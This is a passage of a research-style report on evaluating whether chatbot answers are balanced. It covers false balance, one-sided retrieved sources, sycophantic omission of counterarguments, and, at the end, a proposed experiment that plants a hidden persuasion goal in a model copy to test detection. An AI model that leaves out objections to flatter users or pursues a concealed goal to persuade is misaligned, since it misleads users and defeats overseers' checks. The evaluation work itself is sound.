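1. Copy out the points that the response asserts for one side, along with their support. Leave out the verdict and everything from the other side.
2. Ask someone who holds that view to write a case of about the same length.
3. Have the judge pick the more cogent of the two, in both orders, without saying who wrote which or that the test has another half.
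4. Do the same for the other side in a separate session.

A judge's opinion of nuclear power should affect both texts in each comparison about equally, so most of it will cancel out. The results can be turned into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses to rank arguments on a topic from pairwise comparisons. If two cases have strengths s₁ and s₂, the chance that the first wins is

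P = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Suppose the human-written cases have a strength of 1. If the model's cases for nuclear power win 50% of their comparisons with the human-written ones, their strength is also 1. If its cases against it win 20%, their strength is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the model argues well below the human standard on that side.

The method fails if one of the human writers is much better than the other, so other people on each side should approve the cases before use. It can also fail if the judge rates one side so low that it can't distinguish that side's good cases from its bad ones, which would push the results towards 50%. To check for this, the evaluator can weaken a few cases on each side, such as by removing their evidence, and see whether the judge detects the change equally often on both. The same check would reveal a model that includes weak counterarguments on purpose.

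### Asking people who hold the view

People who hold a view are best placed to say whether it has been fairly stated. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *Ideological Turing Test*, in which someone tries to argue for the other side so well that its supporters take them for one of their own. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass this test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support".

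Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) applied the idea in *The Ideological Turing Test* by asking 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccines. Ten other people from each side then rated their agreement with each reason on a seven-point scale, without knowing the writer's position. A reason written by an opponent passed if its rating at least matched the average for genuine supporters' reasons, rounded to the nearest point. About 54% of these reasons passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. The researchers had removed insults and put every reason in the first person, so unedited reasons would probably have done worse.

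A simpler rule, with no comparison to genuine supporters, required raters to "agree" or "strongly agree". Under it, only 32% of the vegans' attempts to give non-vegans' reasons passed, compared with 71% of the non-vegans' attempts at vegans' reasons. This gap arose because non-vegans rated even their own side's reasons only 4.5 out of 7 on average, not because the vegans were worse at the task. An evaluator testing a model should therefore mix the model's arguments with some by real supporters. Otherwise, if one side's raters are hard to please, the model will seem to have treated that side badly.

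Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a version closer to Caplan's, in which 746 American partisans guessed whether statements came from real supporters or impostors. Both parties' impostors were convincing. But a model could pass either version by giving three popular reasons for a side and omitting a stronger fourth. The forum post *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a stricter test that forbids leaving out relevant information and adds long questioning by experts. This would be far too expensive for thousands of responses but might be feasible for a few important topics.

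Asking people whether a whole answer is fair is cheaper, but the evaluator has to ask people on both sides. Stray and colleagues also had GPT write one-sided answers and balanced answers that gave each side a short paragraph. Conservatives and liberals approved of the balanced answers almost equally, at 0.68 and 0.69. But people rated one-sided answers they agreed with about as fair as the balanced ones, differing by no more than 2% on average. A high fairness rating from the side an answer favours is therefore almost no evidence of balance. The other side's rating is much more informative, especially if the evaluator also asks those raters for the best argument the answer left out.

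## Ruling out innocent causes of a one-sided answer

Suppose opponents of nuclear power read a model's answer and name a strong objection that it left out. The model may have omitted the objection because it favours nuclear power, but there are at least five innocent explanations. An evaluator can test each one by changing one thing and asking again.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
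|---|---|---|
| The evidence favours one side | Ask settled questions whose answers suit different political sides | The model follows the evidence, whichever side it helps |
| The user asked for one side | Ask for the opposite side, and ask neutrally | The omissions switch sides with the request |
| The answer was short | Remove the length limit | The omissions shrink, and the short answers left out both sides about equally often |
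| The retrieved sources were one-sided | Supply balanced sources, opposite ones or none | The lean follows the sources |
| The training data lean one way | Compare languages, other companies' models, and the model before and after its final training | The lean varies with the language, or unrelated models share it |

### When the evidence favours one side

If the evidence strongly favours one side, an accurate answer will be lopsided and an evenly split one will mislead. The best-known study of this problem looked at newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 stories about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Over that period, the UN's climate panel concluded with growing confidence that human activity was contributing to the warming. The researchers found 340 stories that dealt with the cause:

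- 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones.
- 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution.
- 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution.
- 6% presented only the human contribution.

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the second group best matched the science, so the most balanced stories were less accurate than some lopsided ones. They attributed this to a professional norm of giving both sides rather than to the reporters' politics. Following that norm can take the place of checking a claim when a reporter lacks the time or expertise. A text can therefore misrepresent the evidence in a consistent direction even if its writer doesn't want to favour that side. Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* describes a later study by Maxwell Boykoff, which found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers were no longer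 significantly out of line with the scientific consensus.

Telling readers where the experts stand does not fully solve the problem. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 people what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with, disagreed with or was uncertain about one of four claims. Some people also read one comment from each side. On one claim, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. On claims with this kind of consensus, people who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide policy. On claims that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

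Koehler found a similar but modest effect with film reviews, and did not test climate or vaccines, on which many people already have firm opinions. Stating the expert consensus on climate does seem to help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that doing so led readers to give less weight to climate change deniers. But a chatbot that states the consensus in one clause and then gives each side a paragraph could still leave users thinking that experts are divided.

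Studies disagree about how often chatbots produce false balance. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that many answers strayed from the scientific consensus or hedged in a way that created false balance. The 49.6% includes every kind of problem, so it is not an estimate of false balance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice.

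Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found almost no false balance in 135,000 responses that three small open models gave about climate change, vaccines and evolution. On climate, the ratings for false balance stayed near the bottom of the scale whether the user sounded neutral or sceptical. Many of Cheon's questions had a clear answer, such as whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming. Questions about nutrition or stem cells probably leave more room for a dubious opposing view. Current chatbots may do better than the models in either study, but an evaluator should test both kinds of question.

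### The accuracy objection

The main objection to scoring balance at all is that it penalises accuracy by rewarding false balance. Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, and that a model aiming for neutrality may therefore have to include worse information. An evaluator who scored the newspaper stories by raw tilt would rank the 53% that gave both sides equal attention above the 35% that best matched the science.

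An evaluator could respond by scoring balance only on contested questions, but it can be hard to tell which those are. Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at stories about what to *do* about warming, and treated it as a failing that 78% of them gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent action. A blog post, Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), objects that this confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do. The objection seems right, because scientists can establish the cause of warming, but whether to accept higher fuel prices to slow it depends partly on values. But policy questions also have factual parts, as the economists' near-unanimity about carbon taxes suggests. An evaluator can divide a question such as "Should we tax carbon?" into its parts, grade the factual ones for accuracy, and score balance on the rest.

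Another reply is to weight each side by the evidence, so that the baseline tilt, D₀, is no longer a simple count of key points. Koehler's economists can supply an example. For the carbon tax claim,

D₀ = (93 − 2) / (93 + 2) = 0.96

The economists split almost evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing, so D₀ is (38 − 36)/(38 + 36), or 0.03. An answer that treats both sides equally has a raw tilt of 0. Its corrected tilt would be −0.03 on the minimum wage, which is close to fair, and −0.96 on the carbon tax, which is a sign of false balance.

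However, the number of experts on a side is only a rough guide to the strength of its arguments. Few questions have such a panel, and whoever picks the experts can slant the result. It would also be absurd to require 46 sentences supporting the carbon tax for every sentence opposing it. The weights are better used to decide which side should get more room than to set an exact ratio.

A third approach tries to avoid weighing the evidence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as inconsistency. By this definition, someone who says "I hate cats" isn't necessarily biased against cats, because they may dislike all animals equally. The researchers pair subjects with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and make the same favourable and critical requests about both. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique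 of Christianity, but when asked for the same about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique, a difference that neither answer would have revealed by itself.

One judge in this test looks for differences in framing between the paired answers, and another rates how helpful each answer is. The second judge is necessary because a model that hedged every answer would be consistent but of little use. Even with both judges, the test still depends partly on evidence, because someone has to decide which subjects deserve equal treatment. If one president had a much better record than the other, a model that praised both equally would overrate the worse one. Asking for the case for and against the same policy avoids comparing two subjects, but the evidence may still favour one of the answers.

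These replies make a balance score fairer, but they don't show whether a particular model leans because of the evidence. To find out, an evaluator can ask settled questions whose answers suit different political sides. In the United States, the left is generally more comfortable with the conclusion that humans are causing global warming. The right may be more comfortable with the claim that consumers benefit when taxis can charge more at busy times, which 86% of Koehler's economists accepted and 4% rejected. A model that follows the evidence should state both plainly. If it hedges only the conclusions that suit the right across a few dozen questions of each kind, the evidence is a poor explanation for its lean.

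### When the request or the format is one-sided

The easiest check is to reverse the request and compare the two answers. GPT-5 deep research's answers about banning bottled water, for example, switched sides when the question was reversed, so the request explains their lean. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores such pairs by having a judge rate how much each answer hedges, then subtracting the pro answer's rating from the con answer's. If the request is the only cause of the lean, the two answers should hedge about equally and the score should be near zero. If answers for one political side carry more caveats across many topics, something besides the request is also contributing.

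A short answer can be one-sided by chance. Suppose a model with no preference picks arguments at random from a list with five on each side. If the answer has room for only two, both will be on the same side 44% of the time. With three arguments the figure is 17%, and with four it is 5%. A length limit can therefore produce many one-sided answers, but they would favour each side about equally often. In the *Washington Post*'s test, nearly all the one-sided answers from OpenAI's model leaned left, so the 30-word limit can't have been the only cause.

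The format of an answer can have the same effect as its length. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for a yes or no and a brief explanation. In most conditions, none of the answers reasoned about both sides, and in no condition did more than 11% do so. The main exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, on which the models tended to avoid a direct yes or no. An evaluator should repeat such questions without the yes-or-no instruction before concluding that a model ignores the other side.

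### One-sided sources

Many chatbots search the web or a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the documents are one-sided, the answer may be too. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They made two versions of a collection of about 52,000 documents, one with added documents that supported a position on each topic and one with added documents that opposed it. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and concluded that all 252 made verifiable claims backed by their sources.

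The system retrieved five documents for each question, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of three to five sentences using only those documents. GPT-5 mini then labelled each answer pro, neutral or con. The stance score is the share of pro answers minus the share of con answers, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

| Added share of the pro and con documents on a topic | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
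|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Both columns show the same model, and only the documents it read differed. An answer can therefore be one-sided even when the model has no preference. Four models from other companies also shifted towards the added documents when the share of those documents was highest, though Gemma shifted only slightly when the documents were opposed.

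Telling Claude to weigh both sides did little to correct the lean. At the highest share, this instruction changed the scores from +0.373 to +0.256 and from −0.325 to −0.291. Giving it two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral instead brought the scores to +0.153 and +0.038. Doing both brought them to +0.024 and +0.019. The experiment probably overstates how much sources influence an ordinary chatbot, because the model had instructions to use only the retrieved documents.

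*MillStone* measured how far supplied arguments change a model's stance when it has to choose a side. It put neutral questions to nine models, five of them on all 107 issues and four on the ten most disputed. The models answered with no arguments supplied, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for each side. The study used six wordings of every question and ran each 15 times.

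Some of the changes were large. When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Adding a single dissenting argument could also make a large difference. Llama 3.1 405B took a position against the Affordable Care Act every time when given only arguments against the law, but only 6.7% of the time when one argument in favour was included.

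Complete reversals like these were not typical, however. *MillStone* scores a model from 0 to 100 according to how often arguments reverse its usual choice and by how much, and the five models tested on every issue averaged only 5.2 to 7.1. Even a model that started with a firm view and always joined the side with more arguments would score only about 33, but the averages still suggest that the models kept their usual choice on most issues. Each of the five had some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its choice. A model's sources can't be causing its lean if the lean remains when they all argue for the other side.

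The models in such experiments might be agreeing with what they take to be the user's opinion instead of responding to the arguments. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested this by swapping in arguments from other questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of 30 questions with no arguments, 43% with one-sided arguments on the topic, and 7% with arguments from other questions. The content of the arguments therefore mattered. But the swap doesn't completely rule out sycophancy, because the model can't tell what the user thinks about a question from an argument about a different topic.

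To test a chatbot that searches the web, an evaluator should save the pages it retrieves and label the side each one supports. The evaluator should then repeat the questions with search turned off, and again with a balanced set of pages, to see how much of the lean came from the sources.

### A lean in the training data

A model may also give one-sided answers because of its training text. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) suggests that models usually give mainstream answers to technical questions because the mainstream view dominates online text on those subjects. In the same way, a model could pick up the arguments of whichever political side writes more.

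*MillStone* describes two earlier studies that point to different stages of training as a source of bias. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that training models on politically biased text shifted their answers. Rozado found in 2024 that models were relatively unbiased before fine-tuning (the later training that turns a general text predictor into a chatbot) and leaned left after it. If Rozado's result holds for current models, the examples and ratings that companies use in fine-tuning affect a model's lean more than the internet text does.

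An evaluator can check whether training data caused the lean by asking the same questions in several languages. *Clash of Languages*, like Lim and Röttger's study, found that political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. A model learns from different text in each language, so such a shift suggests that the data are responsible. A lean that a developer built in deliberately would probably appear in every language, although a developer could target just one.

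Comparing models from different companies also helps. All eight models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study tilted the same way, and similar training data and methods are a more likely reason than a plan shared by rival companies. A model that leans much further than its rivals, or in the opposite direction, needs another explanation. The most direct comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning, but outsiders can make it only if the company releases both versions.

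A lean learned from training data is innocent only in that nobody intended it. The model is still partial, and its users get the same lopsided answers as they would if someone had slanted it on purpose. Intent does matter to a buyer applying the American executive order, which forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally.

### How often an alarm would be right

The following example, in which all the rates are invented, shows why skipping these comparisons is a mistake even when the tilt score is extreme.

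Suppose 2% of AI systems have a hidden goal of promoting one side, and a test flags any system whose answers tilt past a certain limit. The test flags 80% of the systems with a hidden goal and 15% of the others, whose answers are lopsided for innocent reasons. Out of 1,000 systems, it would flag 16 of the 20 with a hidden goal and 147 of the 980 without one. Only 16 of the 163 flagged systems, or about 10%, would have a hidden goal.

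In general, if b is the share of systems with a hidden goal, s the share of those that set off the alarm, and f the share of the others that do, then

share of alarms that are true = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If a controlled comparison removes most of the innocent causes and cuts the false alarm rate from 15% to 1%, about 10 of the 980 innocent systems set off the alarm, along with the same 16 partial systems as before. About 62% of the alarms are then true.

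That figure depends heavily on how common hidden goals are. If only 0.2% of systems had one, about 14% of the alarms would be true, even with the controlled comparison. If 2% of systems had one but the comparison caught only 40% of them instead of 80%, about 45% of the alarms would be true.

Repeating the original test would not help as much. Repeats can remove false alarms due to chance, but a system that leans because of its sources or training data will probably lean again.

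## Whether balance falls when the model knows the user's view

Sycophancy is the easiest cause of a one-sided answer to test for, because an evaluator can add, remove or reverse the user's opinion without changing the question. One user might ask only "Should my country build new nuclear power stations?" Another might first write "I've always thought nuclear power was the only sensible option." If the answers to the second user regularly leave out objections that the answers to the first contain, the stated opinion is almost certainly the cause.

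### The belief-revealed comparison

The evaluator asks each question in three versions: with no opinion, with an opinion in favour and with an opinion against. The opinion should be a separate sentence that contains no argument and, unlike DeepTRACE's leading questions, no request for support.

The main measure is the fall in coverage of the points that oppose the user's view:

opposing drop = coverage of opposing points (neutral prompt) − coverage of opposing points (belief revealed)

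For a supporter of nuclear power, the opposing points are the objections. For an opponent, they are the arguments in favour. Suppose the reference set has five key points on each side, and the model's answers assert these numbers of them:

| Prompt | Points for | Points against | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| User in favour | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| User against | 2 | 3 | −0.20 |

Coverage of arguments against the user's view falls by 40 percentage points for the supporter (from 3/5 to 1/5) and by 20 for the opponent (from 3/5 to 2/5). The evaluator should also check coverage of the arguments the user agrees with. If it falls just as far, the answer has become shorter rather than more flattering.

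Having both opinions also makes it possible to separate sycophancy from a fixed lean. If T₊ is the tilt for a user in favour and T₋ the tilt for a user against, then

sycophancy = (T₊ − T₋) / 2

fixed lean = (T₊ + T₋) / 2

In the example, the sycophancy is 0.40 and the fixed lean towards nuclear power is 0.20. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, warn that sycophancy can average out across users, so that a model expresses a wide range of views overall while giving each user only their own view back.

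Christian and Mazor (2026) used the same logic on 60 disputes in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They put the user on each side of every dispute and presented the sides in both orders, which made 240 prompts. A model that judged only the content would support a position equally often whether or not it was the user's. Their test measures which side the model supports, so an evaluator looking for omissions would also have to score the arguments.

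### PluralEval

A version of the comparison that does score coverage comes from Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Their framework, PluralEval, takes its reference sets from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. It works in four steps:

1. Split every comment into atomic opinions, each of which makes a single point.
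2. Group the opinions that say the same thing, and summarise each group as one viewpoint.
3. Ask a model for several possible opinions on the thread's question, as one list.
4. Have an LLM judge check which of the crowd's viewpoints appear in the list.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only threads with enough contradictory viewpoints and compared neutral prompts with prompts that revealed a user's belief. Coverage of viewpoints fell systematically when the prompt revealed the belief, with the models suppressing views opposed to the user's. This doesn't show that the models were more sycophantic toward one political camp than another. Testing that would require comparing the drops for users on opposite sides.

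The drop in coverage is surprising because asking a model for, say, ten possible opinions practically amounts to asking for views the user doesn't hold. Coverage might drop more in ordinary answers, but PluralEval hasn't measured this. A reviewer objected that real users get one answer rather than many. The researchers replied that the model does write a single response, and they left answers without a list to future work.

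Revealing a user's belief also affected the models' judgement of what other people think. In one experiment on the personal disputes, GPT-4.1 was asked which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. This result concerns judgements of popularity rather than coverage, but a model that underestimates how many people hold an opposing view might be more likely to leave it out.

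### What the reviewers questioned

The paper's reviewers asked whether the LLM judge could reliably match opinions to viewpoints. Mundada and colleagues responded by having two people check 100 of the judge's verdicts, balanced between matches and non-matches. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time (a kappa of about 0.6). In most of its errors, it counted opinions as matches when they were on the same subject as a viewpoint but subtly different.

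PluralEval may underestimate how much balance falls when the model knows the user's view. It argues that its judge is equally lenient with every model, so comparisons between models still hold. But this comparison is between prompts, and the judge may not be equally lenient with both. If a model softens an objection because the user would dislike it, the result is the kind of near miss that a lenient judge accepts.

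A reviewer also wanted evidence that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more diverse. The researchers replied that people could judge this only if they knew all the viewpoints in the crowd. The reply is fair, because Palomino and colleagues' crowd workers were poor at detecting imbalance even when they could see all the arguments.

Other concerns were about the reference sets. Some viewpoints might be near-duplicates, and the only evidence against this is that annotators preferred the researchers' grouping to a rival method's 65.5% of the time. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and ideologically skewed, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. These problems matter less here than they would for a single coverage score, because responses to both prompts are compared with the same list. A skewed list is unlikely to create a drop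 in coverage by itself, but it can hide one. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints that its collection method captures.

The evidence is weakest on what causes the behaviour. The paper attributes it to preference alignment, the stage of training in which models learn from people's ratings of their answers. A reviewer suggested comparing open models before and after that stage, but the researchers haven't yet done so.

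### Measuring agreement alone

Most tests of sycophancy record whether the model agrees with the user, without checking which arguments it gives. One of the simplest is SWAY, from Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*. It adds a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case" to a question, and compares how often the model answers yes:

S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

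P₊ is the share of yes answers when the added sentence favours yes, and P₋ is the share of yes answers when it favours no. The constant τ, one in a million, prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes 80% of the time when the sentence favours yes and 20% of the time when it favours no, S is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.60. If the added sentence has no effect on the model's answers, S is 0.

The researchers tested six models on moral disputes, choices between two written answers, and questions from DebateQA. Average scores on DebateQA ranged from −0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to resist the user's opinion, to 0.66 for Gemma 3 4B. Models generally agreed more when the user sounded more certain, especially when the user told the model to consider the opinion.

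Extreme scores are hard to interpret. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 in one condition, which is possible only if it almost never chose the reference answer after the opposing nudge. The score then depends mainly on τ, and with a τ of 0.001 the same behaviour would score about 3. Some questions are also unsuitable. "Does cancel culture promote accountability or suppress free speech?" has no yes-or-no answer, so a model has little basis for its choice except the nudge.

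The more important limit is that every response was a single word. SWAY can detect that a model told a supporter of nuclear power "yes" and an opponent "no", but the responses contained no arguments whose balance could be measured.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) scores full answers, which are closer to what users see. LLM judges estimate how likely the user seems to think a claim is, and how likely the model's answer makes it sound. The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the second estimate on the first, with both in log-odds. At a score of 28, if a user with no opinion gets an answer that makes a claim sound 50% likely, a user who seems 90% sure the claim is true gets one that makes it sound about 65% likely.

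Among flagship models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from almost 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. When users instead assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19. A model that scores well in conversation may therefore score poorly when the user asks for, say, a briefing or a letter.

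The ranking of models is more dependable than the scores. Two language models wrote the test prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one than on prompts from the other. Claude's near-zero score may partly be an average of different results on the two sets of prompts.

The Pander Score probably picks up some omissions, because an answer that drops its objections will often sound more confident, but it can't identify them. A model could say that the evidence on nuclear power is uncertain and still list only the advantages.

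Researchers at Meta include omission in their test, SycoDrift. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object that agreement is often appropriate, as when the user is right, so they count it only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Their judge sorts answers into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, with "omission" fifth, between neutral and implicit validation. But their main results combine the types into two overall measures, which can't show how much of any change comes from omissions.

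SycoDrift also shows that a user's opinion can affect a model's answer even when the user doesn't state it. Many chatbots now store a profile of each user. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An evaluator testing a chatbot with a memory should therefore reveal the user's belief through a stored profile as well as in the prompt.

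### Whether models that agree more also omit more

No published study seems to have tested whether agreeing with the user correlates with omitting opposing arguments. A model can do either without the other. It might tell a supporter of nuclear power "I agree, though you should know about the cost overruns and the waste", or it might decline to take a side and then mention only the advantages.

The nearest evidence comes from *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examined the written reasoning of models that gave in to a user. Some of this reasoning presented only the advantages of the user's option and ignored the trade-offs and counterarguments. But the paper looked for such patterns in sycophantic answers, so the finding can't show that these omissions are more common there than in other answers.

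Different forms of sycophancy may also not share a cause. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) disabled parts of two small models that supported agreement with users' factual errors. This did not consistently reduce overly kind feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their moral views. If these behaviors don't share a mechanism, omitting counterarguments may also have a separate one.

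The missing study would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could score the answers from an agreement test for their coverage of opposing points, then compare the two results model by model. With 18 models, as in the Pander Score study, a correlation would have to be about 0.47 or higher to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a weak relationship. Comparing individual answers within each model would give many more data points. Until such a study is done, a low agreement score is not a reason to skip the test for omissions.

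### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use a mathematical model to show that sycophancy can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. In the model, a user has seen some data, d₀, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to hypotheses that make the data more likely. The user picks a hypothesis, h\*, and tells the chatbot about it.

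An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and gives examples of how the world is, so the user's beliefs approach the truth as the examples accumulate. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be typical if h\* were true. The user takes them for a fair sample and becomes increasingly certain of h\*, whether or not it is correct.

Now consider a large group of such users, who pick each hypothesis as often as their current beliefs suggest. The chatbot returns whatever each person's hypothesis predicts, so across the group the new data, d₁, are exactly what people already expected. The group's average belief in any hypothesis h therefore stays where it was:

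average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Individuals become more confident, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

A model can make a user more confident in a view by giving only sound arguments for it. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that 80% of the sound arguments about nuclear power favour it and that only 50% do. The model gives five sound arguments, all in favour. If the user treats them as a random sample, they are (0.8/0.5)⁵, or about 10, times as likely if the true share is 80%, so the user's belief in the 80% figure rises from 50% to 91%. Three arguments for and two against would have lowered it to 40%.

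Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave another sequence, for three rounds. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12 but would have to revise that guess after 2-8-14.

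| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a preset random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions became more confident, even though only about 6% of them found the rule. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find it, but they learned that their guess was wrong. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule.

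Some of these differences are uncertain. The difference between people whose chatbot fitted their guesses (8.4%) and those whose chatbot contradicted them (14.1%) was not statistically significant. People who saw random sequences were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating, at 16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot fitted their guesses.

The experiment also can't show that the ordinary chatbot was responding to people's guesses. After 2-4-6, a sequence such as 8-10-12 is the obvious continuation whatever the user thinks. Whenever the chatbot chose its own sequences, it had seen the guess, so the experiment had no equivalent of a neutral prompt. The study therefore gives good evidence of how selected examples affect people, but weaker evidence that sycophancy caused the selection.

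### Sycophancy or reasonable updating

The main objection to all these tests is that a model should sometimes change its answer because of what users tell it. Bhalla and Gligorić reply that SWAY's nudges contain no facts or arguments, so any shift is a response to pressure. Botas and colleagues use two language models to screen out prompts that introduce new evidence. But a user's opinion alone may still be some evidence, though weak, since people are sometimes right.

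Shapira and colleagues argue that models agree with users' factual errors largely because they update on whatever they read and give the user's word too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied its source. The user's endorsement swayed the models more than an unnamed friend's, but far less than a professor's or a textbook's. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer followed the credible source more often than the user.

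It also made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer. This counts against the idea that models agree with users to please them. But in both cases the researchers told the model that its score depended only on being correct, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

A low sycophancy score can be a sign that a model resists suggestions whoever makes them. In one test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Instructions to resist the user's influence also made models less likely to accept suggestions from credible sources.

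These models answered with a single letter, so the study did not directly measure whether they leave out arguments. The updating defence seems much weaker for such omissions. A user's support for nuclear power may be slight evidence that building reactors is a good idea, but it is no evidence that the last ones opened on budget, so the cost objection is as relevant as before. If anything, a supporter probably knows the arguments in favour already and would learn more from the objections.

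A test can separate the two explanations by varying who speaks and whether they offer evidence:

| Added before the question | What reasonable updating would do to the objections |
|---|---|
| "I think we should build them." | Leave them in |
| "A friend of mine thinks we should build them." | Leave them in |
| The user's opinion, plus real evidence that costs are falling | Weaken or rebut the cost objection only |
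| The same evidence from an official report, with no opinion | Weaken or rebut the cost objection only |

The difference between the opposing drops in the first two rows shows how much of the effect depends on the opinion being the user's. In the last two rows, the evaluator should calculate the drop using only the objections other than cost. A model that stops mentioning nuclear waste after reading about construction costs isn't updating on the evidence. If the evidence doesn't change how the model treats the cost objection, a small drop in the first row may only mean that the model ignores whatever it is told.

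## Whether imbalance reveals a hidden goal to persuade or deceive

A model that leaves out the same objections whatever the user believes isn't flattering anyone. It may just have a habit, or it may be trying to win people over or keep something from them. To learn whether a balance score can detect such a goal, researchers would have to plant one and see whether the score finds it:

1. Make two copies of a model, one with a goal, such as winning support for nuclear power, and one without.
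2. Keep the goal out of the answers, and don't tell whoever scores them which copy wrote which answer.
3. Ask both copies the same questions and score the answers for balance.
4. Calculate how well the scores separate the two copies.

A common measure for the last step is the AUROC, the chance that a random answer from the copy with the goal looks more lopsided than a random answer from the other copy. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of the two copies' answers.

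The test would be stricter with a third copy of the model that has no hidden goal but leans for an innocent reason, such as one-sided sources. If this copy scores about the same as the copy with the goal, the balance score detects leaning, whatever the cause. If hidden goals are rare, even a balance score that passes the test will raise many false alarms.

No published experiment seems to have done all of this. Several have planted a goal, and those that hid it best come closest to doing so.

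### A secret instruction in an everyday assistant

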